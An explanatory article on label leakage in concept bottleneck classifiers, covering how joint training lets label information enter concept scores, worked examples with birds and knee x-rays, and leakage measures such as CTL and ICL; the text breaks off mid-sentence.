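# Label leakage into concept-based explanations, and freezing the encoder as a safeguard

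## What are an encoder, an interpretable head and label leakage?

A concept-based classifier is a neural network that predicts a label in two steps. It first scores a list of concepts that people have names for, then computes the label from those scores, which also serve as the explanation. Researchers build such models for settings like medicine, where a user wants to check a prediction against findings she can look for herself. A known weakness of the design is label leakage, in which the concept scores can carry information about the label that the concepts themselves do not contain. The explanation then partly restates the label. One safeguard is to freeze the network that feeds the concept scores, holding its weights fixed while the rest of the model learns. Another safeguard is to train that network beforehand without the labels.

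The standard model of this kind is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named and put into its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Two-step classifiers had existed since at least 2009, but ordinary networks, which predict the label directly from the input, soon became more accurate.

### From photograph to species

Take a photograph of a bird. The encoder (other names are backbone and feature extractor) turns the pixels into a vector of features, a long row of numbers without names. The concept layer maps that vector to one score per named concept, here one for "curved beak" and one for "red wing". The label predictor maps the two scores to a species. Concept layer and label predictor together form the interpretable head, the part that a person can read. In symbols:

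x → h(x) → s = g(h(x)) → f(s)

Here x is the photograph, h the encoder, g the concept layer, s the list of concept scores and f the label predictor. The true concept values are c and the true label is y.

Koh and colleagues' model for knee x-rays shows the division clearly. A standard image network, ResNet-18, extracts the features, a single layer turns them into ten clinical concepts such as joint space narrowing, and a small three-layer network uses those concepts to predict an arthritis grade. For birds, they used a different encoder, Inception-v3, and a label predictor with one linear layer. Each species therefore has one weight per concept, so a reader can see how much a red wing counts towards it. Many papers treat the encoder and concept layer as one function, but the distinction matters for freezing because the concept layer keeps learning after the encoder is frozen.

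A concept score can be soft or hard. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a soft score as a real number that corresponds to confidence that the concept is present, so 0.9 for "red wing" means fairly high confidence that the bird has one. A hard score is that number rounded to 0 or 1. Some models pass on the logit, the unbounded number that a squashing function turns into a probability, which also counts as soft. In principle, a soft score can take a different value for every species, instead of only sorting photographs into two groups as a hard score does.

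Much of the evidence on these models comes from one set of photographs, CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 pictures of 200 species from Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, marked 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. The workers were not birding experts and their answers were inconsistent. One might call a belly red and another rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow pictures, every crow picture was labelled as having black wings. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112.

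After that vote, all training photographs of a species share the same concept values, even those in which the wing is hidden. Two knee x-rays with the same grade, by contrast, can have different concept values. Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that its pictures overlap with ImageNet, a large image collection commonly used to pretrain encoders. Some of the test photographs may therefore already be among an encoder's training images.

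### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes that all use two losses. L_C penalises the distance between a concept score and the true concept value, and L_Y penalises a wrong label. The index i runs over photographs and j over concepts, and s(x) is short for g(h(x)).

Independent training fits the two parts separately:

encoder and concept layer: minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(sⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

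label predictor: minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The label predictor learns from the true concept values, but at test time it has to work with predicted ones.

Sequential training fits the encoder and concept layer in the same way, then holds the scores fixed and fits the label predictor to them:

label predictor: minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(s(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

This lets the label predictor adjust to how the scores actually behave, for instance to a "red wing" score that rarely exceeds 0.8 on one species.

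Joint training fits everything at once:

all parts: minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(s(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(sⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The number λ sets how much weight training gives the concepts relative to the label. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier that doesn't use the concept annotations, and as λ approaches infinity, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee dataset and λ = 0.01 for the bird dataset, which gave the highest label accuracy among the models that kept high concept accuracy.

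Of the three regimes, only joint training lets the label loss change the encoder's weights. In the other two, the encoder learns from the concept annotations, on top of whatever it learned in pretraining. But if the pretraining used the same labels, for example because the developer started from a finished species classifier, the encoder has learned from the labels under all three regimes.

### Label leakage and inter-concept leakage

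The definitions use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Mutual information is zero if A and B are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy, or total uncertainty, of either one.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define label leakage by a comparison. A concept score leaks if it carries more information about the label than the true value of the concept does:

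I(sⱼ; y) > I(cⱼ; y)

Their term is concepts-task leakage, which other papers shorten to task leakage. To illustrate the inequality, suppose four species are equally common and a model gives every photograph of a species the same two scores.

| Species | Red wing (true) | Curved beak (true) | "Red wing" score | "Curved beak" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | yes | no | 0.85 | 0.10 |
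| C | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| D | no | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With four equally likely species, the uncertainty about the label is two bits. Knowing whether the wing is really red halves the candidates, which removes one bit. The "red wing" score removes both bits, because each of its four values belongs to a single species. So one bit of the score's information about the label does not come from the redness of the wing, although a person would read both 0.95 and 0.85 as "red wing, fairly certain".

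Some papers define leakage more broadly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as any information in the learned representation that lies outside the concept set. A score that varied with the brightness of the photograph would leak under this definition, but under Parisini and colleagues' definition it would leak the label only if brightness helped to identify the species. The narrower definition suits studies of whether an explanation restates its own conclusion, and more recent work also uses it, including *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

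Inter-concept leakage is the same comparison between two different concepts. It occurs when two scores share more information with each other than the two true concepts do:

I(sᵢ; sⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ), for i ≠ j

In this formula, i and j both stand for concepts. The true concepts in the table are unrelated, because half of the red-winged species have curved beaks and so do half of the others. Their mutual information is zero, but the scores share one bit, because anyone who knows the exact "red wing" score also knows whether the beak is curved.

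The two kinds of leakage occur together in this table, but they don't have to. Suppose each row held a large and a small species with the same wing and beak, and the "red wing" score were slightly higher for the large one, with no other irregularity. The score would then leak the label but carry no extra information about the beak. The named concepts would also be incomplete, because the true values of wing and beak would not distinguish the large species from the small one.

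*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the same inequality for label leakage, but its condition for inter-concept leakage contains a misprint. The printed condition is I(Ĉᵢ; Cᵢ) > I(Cᵢ; Cᵢ), where Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of concept i. The right-hand side is the information a concept shares with itself, which equals its entropy. Nothing can share more information with the concept than that, so the condition can never hold. The diagram accompanying the definition shows a second concept, Cⱼ, which evidently belongs in the formula.

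### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Label accuracy is the share of photographs whose species the model predicts correctly. Concept accuracy is how well the concept scores match the true concept values. Faithfulness means that the explanation describes what the prediction actually depends on. The response to interventions is how the predicted label changes when a person replaces a concept score with its true value.

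To intervene on a concept in the bird model, Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They could not simply enter a 1 because the label predictor takes logits as input. They also corrected related attributes together, since saying that a wing is red implies that it is not black. Such an intervention changes a number inside the model and does not show cause and effect among real birds.

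The four-species model has perfect concept accuracy once its scores are rounded, and it can also have perfect label accuracy. Yet its label predictor may be using the decimals of the "red wing" score, which rounding would remove, to identify the species. The explanation "red wing and curved beak, therefore species A" would then be unfaithful, even though it describes the bird correctly. Parisini and colleagues point out that, in general, concept accuracy does not reveal leakage.

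They also warn that a good response to interventions does not rule out leakage. In the same toy model, the label predictor could predict the right species whenever a person types in the two true values, but still rely on the decimals when nobody intervenes. Koh and colleagues concluded from their experiments that label accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to determine how effective interventions will be.

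Low leakage in the concept scores does not guarantee faithfulness, which also depends on how the label predictor uses those scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared several architectures and found almost no leakage in one called ECBM, because ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore explain little about how the model reached its answer.

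Researchers disagree about which of these properties to require. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, expect a user to be able to see which concepts matter for the label, predict the label from the concepts alone, and improve the prediction by correcting concepts. The first two are close to faithfulness. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that nobody can test whether leakage makes a model "uninterpretable" until the word has a measurable meaning, and mainly uses the two accuracies and the response to interventions as stand-ins. These three measures don't include faithfulness as defined above, which is probably part of why leakage looks less damaging in that paper than in most others.

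### Why readers take the scores for independent evidence

The design makes it natural to read the concept scores as the reasons for the label. Koh and colleagues write that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". People supplied the concept annotations, and Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, cite this supervision as a reason for "significant trust in model predictions". The order of the steps also matches how a birdwatcher uses a field guide, noting the wing and the beak before looking up the species.

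The reader assumes that the "red wing" score is independent in the sense that it came from the wing and would have been the same had the model made no prediction about the species. The score can still be correlated with the species, since red wings help identify birds precisely because some species have them and others don't. Independence matters for the same reason it does between two radiologists. If the second has read the first one's report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the second had looked only at the x-ray.

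When the assumption fails, the scores mislead people about the world as well as about the model. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that scores the concept "increased tremors" from movement data and uses that score to diagnose Parkinson's disease. If the score predicts the disease very well, a researcher might infer that tremors and Parkinson's are strongly correlated among these patients. That inference is unsafe if the score is leaky, because its predictive power may come from the leaked information.

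Parisini and colleagues use the example of predicting metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other organs, from a biopsy. Suppose a model scores tissue features that a pathologist would recognise and uses those scores to make the prediction. If the label has not leaked into the scores, the clinician can look for the features on the slide, weigh them against the rest of the patient's record, and correct any scores that are wrong. If the label has leaked, a high score for some feature may reflect little more than the model's prediction of metastasis. Because the two cases look the same on her screen, she may mistake the score for independent evidence and choose a treatment with more confidence than the tissue warrants.

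## How does training the encoder on labels put the label into the concept scores?

Joint training adjusts the concept scores to help predict the label, and a score can do this while still counting as correct. A neural network learns by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. When the total loss includes the label loss, the label also influences how these steps change the encoder and the concept layer, and therefore what the "red wing" score responds to.

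### The path of the label loss

Two species, A and B, and two concepts are enough to follow the gradient. Let the label predictor be linear, so that it gives a photograph the probability

p = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)

of showing species A. Here s₁ is the "red wing" score, s₂ is the "curved beak" score, w₁ and w₂ are the label predictor's weights, and σ is a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The label loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right species.

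By the chain rule, the gradient for the encoder's weights θ is a product with one factor for each part of the model, starting from the back:

∂L_Y/∂θ = ∂L_Y/∂s · ∂s/∂h · ∂h/∂θ

The factor ∂L_Y/∂s, which comes from the label predictor, determines which way each concept score moves. In this model it is

∂L_Y/∂sⱼ = (p − y) wⱼ

with y = 1 for species A and y = 0 for species B. The true concept value does not appear in it. If w₁ is positive, every photograph of A pushes the "red wing" score up and every photograph of B pushes it down, whatever colour the wing is. The remaining factors pass that push on to the concept layer and the encoder. These then change so that the score rises on whatever distinguishes the photographs of A, which might be the bird's size or the shape of its tail.

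The concept loss opposes the label loss. If the wing is red, the concept loss is −ln s₁, which pulls the score towards 1 with a force of λ/s₁. The score settles where the two forces balance, which can be some distance from the value the concept annotations alone would give.

Of the three training regimes, only joint training sends this gradient into the encoder.

### Two species that share both concepts

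Suppose that species A and species B both have red wings and curved beaks, so the true concept values are the same for both. Half of the photographs show A and half show B. A model that gives every photograph the concept scores (0.95, 0.95) can do no better than predict each species with probability p = 0.5, so its label loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

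If the model now gives species A the scores (0.95, 0.75) and species B the scores (0.75, 0.95), all four numbers round to "present", so concept accuracy is still 100%. But the "red wing" score minus the "curved beak" score is now +0.20 for A and −0.20 for B, which identifies the species. With w₁ = 20 and w₂ = −20, the label predictor gives the right species a probability of 0.98.

The code lowers one score per photograph from 0.95 to 0.75, which adds ln(0.95/0.75), or about 0.24 nats, to the concept loss. It can reduce the label loss by up to 0.69 nats, so at λ = 1 it lowers the total loss by up to 0.46 nats. At λ = 0.01, the weight that Koh and colleagues used for birds, the increase in concept loss adds only about 0.002 nats to the total loss.

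In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez describe the same kind of code with a cat and a dog. When the model recognises a cat, it scores "fur" slightly above "tail", and when it recognises a dog, it does the reverse. This makes the scores fit the concept annotations slightly worse and the labels much better, and they note that λ below 1 aggravates the problem. They also explain that interventions work less well because setting "fur" to 1 erases whatever the score's exact value had encoded. In the bird example, someone who correctly sets both scores to 1 makes the difference between them zero, and the model's confidence in the right species drops from 0.98 to 0.5.

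Gradient descent can find such a code without anyone designing it. Suppose the scores for both species start near (0.95, 0.95) and the label predictor's weights start at 0.5 and −0.5. For a photograph of A, the label loss pulls the "curved beak" score down with a gradient of magnitude 0.25, while the concept loss pulls it up with one of magnitude 1.05λ. At λ = 0.01 the label loss has a much stronger pull, so the two species' scores separate. Larger weights then lower the label loss further and also strengthen its pull on the scores. At λ = 1 the concept loss has the stronger pull at first, and the code can grow from this starting point only if the weights first exceed about 2.1 in magnitude.

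Raising λ increases the penalty on the code, but training can offset this by making the gap between the two scores smaller. In the table, the higher score is fixed at 0.95 and the lower one varies.

| Lower score | Extra concept loss (nats) | λ at which the cost cancels the largest possible gain | Weight needed for 95% confidence in the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 0.054 | 13 | 59 |
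| 0.94 | 0.011 | 66 | 294 |

So a heavier concept weight discourages the code without excluding it. Eventually, the code can only be read with large weights in the label predictor, which many training recipes penalise. This obstacle is smaller if the label predictor takes logits, as it does in Koh and colleagues' bird model. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to logits of 4.6 and 6.9, which the label predictor can separate with ordinary weights, and the split adds only 0.009 nats to the concept loss.

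### Knee x-rays with a single concept

The toy example shows that the code can help. Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether trained models do something similar. They used 36,369 knee x-rays and the ten clinical concepts from Koh and colleagues' study, but gave each model only one concept, so that all its information about the arthritis grade had to pass through a single score. They repeated this for each concept and each training regime, with five random starts. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the concept's true value.

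| Source of the prediction | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The errors are root mean square errors in the grade, so lower is better. With joint training, one concept score predicted the grade almost as well as ten. The clearest case is the tenth concept, whose true value predicts the grade with an error of 0.80, while its jointly trained score has an error of 0.44. A predicted concept should normally predict the grade less accurately than the true one, because the prediction adds its own mistakes. The errors for the sequential and independent models were much closer to those for the true values, as expected if the label gradient is responsible.

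These models used λ = 1, so a very small concept weight cannot explain the result. But a one-concept model has only one concept term in its loss, while the full model has ten, so the label probably had more influence than it does in the full model. Margeloiu and colleagues do not report how accurately the single scores matched their concepts. Some scores may encode both the concept and the grade, and others may no longer reflect the concept at all.

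On CUB, with all 112 concepts, they examined how the label predictor uses the scores. They used Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, to compute how much each concept contributed to each prediction, and compared the pattern with that of a label predictor working from true concept values. The match, measured by R² (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. Neither is high, so the label gradient accounts for at most part of the mismatch.

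### Synthetic data with a missing concept

Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew exactly how much information the concepts carried. Each example starts from three independent random numbers, x, y and z. The model receives only seven features computed from them, such as sin(x) + x and the sum of the three squares. The three concepts are whether x, y and z are positive, and the label is whether at least two of them are. The dataset had 2,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

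The experiment used three jointly trained models. M1 had one score for each of the three concepts, x, y and z. M2 had scores only for x and y. M3 had those two scores plus a third with no annotations, which the model could have used for z.

M2 should have had trouble predicting the label, which is certain when x and y have the same sign but depends entirely on z when their signs differ. An ordinary network given the true signs of x and y reached an AUC of 0.875, while M2 reached 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. M2's accuracy was above 90% for every λ up to 0.1, compared with 75% for the network given the true signs.

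The 0.875 is also the most anyone could get from the two true signs, which can be confirmed by counting the eight equally likely sign patterns. The same count gives a maximum accuracy of 75%, since the best guess is right in six of the eight patterns. Mahinpei and colleagues put the maximum at about 83%, which appears to be a mistake and makes the amount by which M2 exceeded the maximum look smaller than it was.

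To find where the extra information was, they tried to predict each concept from each score separately. These are the results for λ = 0.1, which generally gave the best balance between concept and label accuracy.

| Model | AUC of the x and y scores for their own concepts | AUC of the same scores for the sign of z |
|---|---|---|
| M1, all three concepts | 0.9995 or higher | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| M2, z missing | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
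| M3, z missing, one free score | 0.9997 or higher | 0.68 and 0.69 |

M2 had stored information about z in the scores for x and y. As in the two-species example, this made the scores slightly less accurate for their own concepts but greatly improved label prediction. At large λ this trade-off became less favorable, and M2's accuracy dropped well below that of an ordinary network.

The free score in M3 restored the accuracy of the other two scores, but it did not remove the information about z from them or reliably represent the missing concept. Its AUC for the sign of z averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs.

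Mahinpei and colleagues did not train these models without the label loss, so the table cannot show how much of the mixing the label gradient caused. In other experiments, they found that soft scores can leak without any label gradient. But M2's near-perfect label accuracy would be hard to explain if nothing had pushed information about z into the two scores.

### When the concepts are already sufficient

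M1 is harder to explain than M2. Its x and y scores carried some information about z, even though it had every concept it needed and a linear label predictor can count how many of three concepts are present.

The gradient suggests a reason, which is easiest to see in an even simpler task. Two unrelated concepts are each present half of the time, and the label is 1 if at least one of them is present. When concept 1 is absent but concept 2 is present, the label is 1, so the label loss pushes the score of concept 1 up. If concept 2 is absent too, the label is 0 and the loss pushes that score down. The score of concept 1 should be equally low in both cases, but it might end up at 0.25 when the label is 1 and 0.05 when it is 0. This difference reveals the label, even though both scores round to "absent".

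The label predictor can be right without this help, because the two true concepts together determine the label. The help still lowers the loss, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the predicted probability of the correct label rises, even after every prediction is right. The true value of concept 1 provides 0.31 of the label's 0.81 bits, so its score could carry up to 0.5 bits more about the label. At λ = 0.01, the force holding the score in place is a hundredth as strong as at λ = 1.

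Parisini and colleagues name four causes of leakage, including a small λ, which they call weak concept supervision, and an incomplete set of concepts, as in M2. Another is a concept representation that can express more than the concept requires. A real number can already do this for a yes-or-no concept, and concept embedding models can express even more because they represent each concept by a vector.

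The remaining cause is a label predictor that cannot represent how the label depends on the concepts. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear label predictor can compute this from the true concept values, but joint training can change the scores so that one can. Let the scores be (0.55, 0.55) when both concepts are present, (0.95, 0.45) or (0.45, 0.95) when only one is, and (0.05, 0.05) when neither is. Every score still rounds to the correct value. The scores sum to 1.40 when the label is 1, and to 1.10 or 0.10 when it is 0, so a threshold at 1.25 classifies every case correctly. Compared with using scores of 0.95 and 0.05 throughout, this raises the concept loss by 0.55 nats on average and can lower the label loss by up to 0.69. A label predictor with a hidden layer could compute the label from the true concept values, so it would not need the altered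 scores.

These causes need different remedies, and raising the concept weight λ addresses only the first. A developer who finds leakage in a jointly trained model should therefore check for missing concepts and an overly simple label predictor before assuming that a higher λ will fix it.

### Bird photographs with and without the label loss

In the most direct recent comparison, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with and without the label loss. Its encoder, BagNet-33, computes each feature from a 33-by-33-pixel patch of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Each concept has its own part of the concept layer and its own learned vector, and its score is the similarity between that vector and the best-matching patch. This design removes several other routes by which the species could enter a score, such as features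 that cover the whole bird.

After training, they froze the scores and fitted a probe, in this case a linear classifier, to predict the species from the 112 scores alone. They did this for both the raw scores and scores rounded to 0 or 1. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from raw scores | Species accuracy from rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
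| Concept loss only | 90.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| Concept and label loss | 70.6% | 55.0% | 55.3% |

With the label loss, the probe could get more information about the species from the concept scores, but the scores described the bird much less accurately. The share of wrong scores rose from about one in ten to three in ten.

The last column shows that the additional species information survived rounding, which would erase the two-species code. The label loss must therefore have moved many scores across the line between "present" and "absent", whereas the two-species code only changes their decimals. This damage is easier to notice because measuring concept accuracy reveals it.

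Joint training does not always do this much damage. In the same audit, a standard jointly trained concept bottleneck model with λ = 3 kept a concept accuracy of 94.8%, and a probe on its scores reached 69.0%. This model used a different encoder and image cropping, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of λ. Still, a developer cannot take high concept accuracy as a sign that the label gradient had no effect.

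Saralajew and colleagues tested the label loss with only one encoder, and the jointly trained runs varied by several percentage points. They present their results as evidence about mechanisms rather than an exact breakdown of causes. The label gradient was not the largest influence they found, because an encoder that sees the whole picture gave 72% probe accuracy without any label loss.

### Heads without concept labels

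In all of these models, concept annotations somewhat limit how much the label loss can shape the concept scores. Many interpretable heads have no such annotations, because few datasets include them. These heads learn their own concepts during training, and a person names each concept afterwards by looking at the images that score highest on it.

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, train such a head together with the encoder. Their basic loss has three terms:

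L = L_Y + α L_R + β L_F

L_Y is the label loss of an ordinary classifier attached to the encoder. L_R penalises the model when a decoder, a network that turns the concept scores back into a picture, fails to reproduce the input. L_F, the fidelity loss, penalises disagreement between the label predicted from the concept scores and the ordinary classifier's prediction. α and β set the relative weights of the losses. The developer can add a concept loss if annotations exist, but the basic version doesn't include one.

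In the two-species example, the penalty of 0.24 nats came entirely from the concept loss. Without that loss, the model can give species A the scores (0.95, 0.05) and species B the scores (0.05, 0.95) and not be penalised for wrong concepts, because the scores are not compared with any annotations. The fidelity loss rewards this outcome, since it trains the scores to reproduce the label prediction they are supposed to explain. Sarkar and colleagues used ten concepts for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. If each score stood for one class, the scores would satisfy both the label loss and the fidelity loss. Only the reconstruction loss discourages this, because the class alone is not enough to reconstruct a picture.

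Reconstruction keeps more of the picture in the scores, but it does not tie any score to a feature a person would recognise. Suppose one score measured the redness of the wing and another the curve of the beak. Replacing them with their sum and their difference would lose no information. The label predictor could adjust its weights to give the same predictions, and a flexible decoder could undo the mixture before reconstructing the picture. Neither loss would change, but a reader could no longer say what either score meant.

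On CUB, this model reached 63.1% accuracy without concept annotations and 65.3% with them. Both figures come from the ordinary classifier, which does not use the concept scores, so they do not measure how much the label leaks into those scores.

Prototype heads have a similar weakness. They compare parts of the picture with learned feature vectors, called prototypes, and use the similarities as scores. The explanation shows the training patch closest to each prototype, perhaps a red wing. In a common version, each prototype is assigned to one species before training, and an additional loss pulls the features of that species' photographs towards it. The encoder can lower this loss by placing all photographs of species A close together in feature space, using anything that distinguishes them from other species. The similarity to the "red wing" patch will then be high for a bird of species A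 even if its wing is out of sight.

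## How can label leakage be detected and measured?

Label accuracy rises both when the model recognises concepts better and when the label leaks into the concept scores, so it cannot distinguish the two. Concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls, so it misses label information encoded in the scores' exact values, as in the two-species example.

Parisini and colleagues found pairs of trained models that match on concept and label accuracy but behave very differently when someone corrects their concepts. They used three synthetic datasets, one tabular and two made of images of simple shapes. For each model they computed an intervention score, which is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concept values minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given those values. A score of zero means that the two predictors are equally accurate on true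 concept values.

| Dataset | Scores and concept weight | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Table of numbers | logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites pictures | logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites pictures | logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes pictures | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
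| 3dshapes pictures | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The last model scores perfectly on both accuracy measures, but when given the correct value of every concept, it is 67 percentage points less accurate than a label predictor trained on those values.

### Information in each score

Parisini and colleagues turn their definition of label leakage into a number, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL). For concept j it is

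CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(sⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the entropy of the label. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

In the two-species example, A and B are equally common, so the label has an entropy of one bit. Both species have red wings. Knowing the true value therefore leaves A and B equally likely:

I(c₁; y) = H(y) − H(y | c₁) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

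The "red wing" score is 0.95 for every A and 0.75 for every B, so it settles the question:

I(s₁; y) = H(y) − H(y | s₁) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

CTL is then (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. It would also be 1 if the two scores were 0.95 and 0.94, because mutual information depends on whether the values differ, not on how much.

Averaging CTL across concepts can hide a serious leak. In the earlier table of four species, the "red wing" score carries two bits about the label where the true value carries one, so its CTL is 0.5. The "curved beak" score carries no extra information, so its CTL is 0. The average is only 0.25, although the "red wing" score alone identifies every species. With 112 concepts, a single leaking score can raise the average far less, so a developer should also look at the individual values.

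The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(sᵢ; sⱼ)/√(H(sᵢ)H(sⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

For the four species this gives 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the two scores share one bit and the true concepts share none. For the two species the second fraction is 0/0, which is undefined, because a concept present in every bird has zero entropy.

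Real scores take many different values, so their mutual information must be estimated rather than read off a table. Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which uses the distances between each example and its nearest neighbours. It needs annotated test examples but no additional neural networks. The older Oracle Impurity Score requires training a small network for every ordered pair of concepts, which would be 12,432 networks for the bird dataset.

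Parisini and colleagues first checked their scores, CTL and ICL, on hard models, which they trained independently and which pass on only zeros and ones. These models should not leak, and both scores stayed close to zero for them, while the Oracle Impurity Score did not. CTL and ICL also identified the leakier model in each of the matched pairs above. Third, they tested whether the scores correlate with the intervention score across models trained with different concept weights.

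| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six synthetic settings | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlation was statistically significant in all eight settings and higher than the older measure's in each. Parisini and colleagues claim the same advantage for ICL, but in their own results its correlation was slightly lower than the older measure's in three synthetic settings. A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation between the skin-lesion models unexplained. CTL is useful for comparing models, but poor at predicting exactly how one of them will respond to a correction.

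They recommend using the CTL and ICL scores to compare models. By their rule, one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about equal. If one model has the higher CTL and the other has the higher ICL, the rule doesn't rank them.

CTL can miss a failure because it compares how much information the concept scores and the true concepts carry about the label, not what that information is. If the "red wing" score of the four-species model responded to the beak instead of the wing, it would still carry one bit about the label. The true wing colour also carries one bit, so CTL would be zero. Concept accuracy would reveal the problem, because the score would be right only half the time.

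CTL and ICL also miss leakage that is spread over several scores. Suppose photographs of species A receive either (0.95, 0.95) or (0.75, 0.75), each half the time, and photographs of species B receive either (0.95, 0.75) or (0.75, 0.95), also half the time each. Each score is high equally often for both species, and across all the photographs neither score predicts the other, so CTL and ICL are both zero. But the two scores match only for species A, and a label predictor with a hidden layer could use that to tell the species apart.

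### Information in all the scores together

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure that catches such a code. It is the information that the whole list of scores s adds about the label for someone who already knows the whole list of true concepts c:

I(y; s | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | s, c)

In the example just given, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the scores remove it, so the leakage is one bit.

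To estimate the two entropies, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. Each classifier's average negative log-probability for the right label on test examples is an estimate of the corresponding entropy. This works only if predictions made with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time, so they first calibrate both classifiers by rescaling their outputs.

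An imperfect classifier overestimates the entropy on average. Because the measure subtracts one overestimate from another, it can be too high or too low, and can even be negative, although true mutual information never is.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. They drew 500 or 2,500 random features, computed the true concepts from the first b of them, and mixed the rest into the scores as leaked information. The label depended on both the concepts and the leaked information. A larger b leaves fewer features to leak, so the estimate should fall as b grows. They repeated the test at 30 leakage levels, with 50 or 200 concepts, two noise levels and between 500 and 10,000 examples.

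The estimate fell in nearly all of these settings, though how smoothly it fell depended on the classifier. Of the three classifiers Makonnen and colleagues tried, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. A few of the smallest experiments gave negative estimates. These tests show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that its value in bits is accurate. A preliminary trial on jointly trained models went as expected, but Makonnen and colleagues left other data, including real datasets, to later work.

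The usual version of CUB would be a poor first dataset for this measure. Saralajew and colleagues note that after the majority vote, each species has a unique list of concept values. The true concepts therefore determine the species, so H(y | c) is zero and the scores cannot add any information about the species. The measure would be zero for every model, however much its individual scores leaked. CTL does not have this problem, since no single yes-or-no attribute can identify one species out of 200.

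### The gap between scores and true concepts

Earlier tests restricted the model to concepts known to be irrelevant to the label. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) instead use all k concepts, starting with those that should be least useful. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest.

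For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train two linear classifiers to predict the label. One receives the true values of the first ℓ concepts, and the other receives the model's scores for the same concepts. The gap is the difference in F₁, a measure of classification quality whose maximum is 1:

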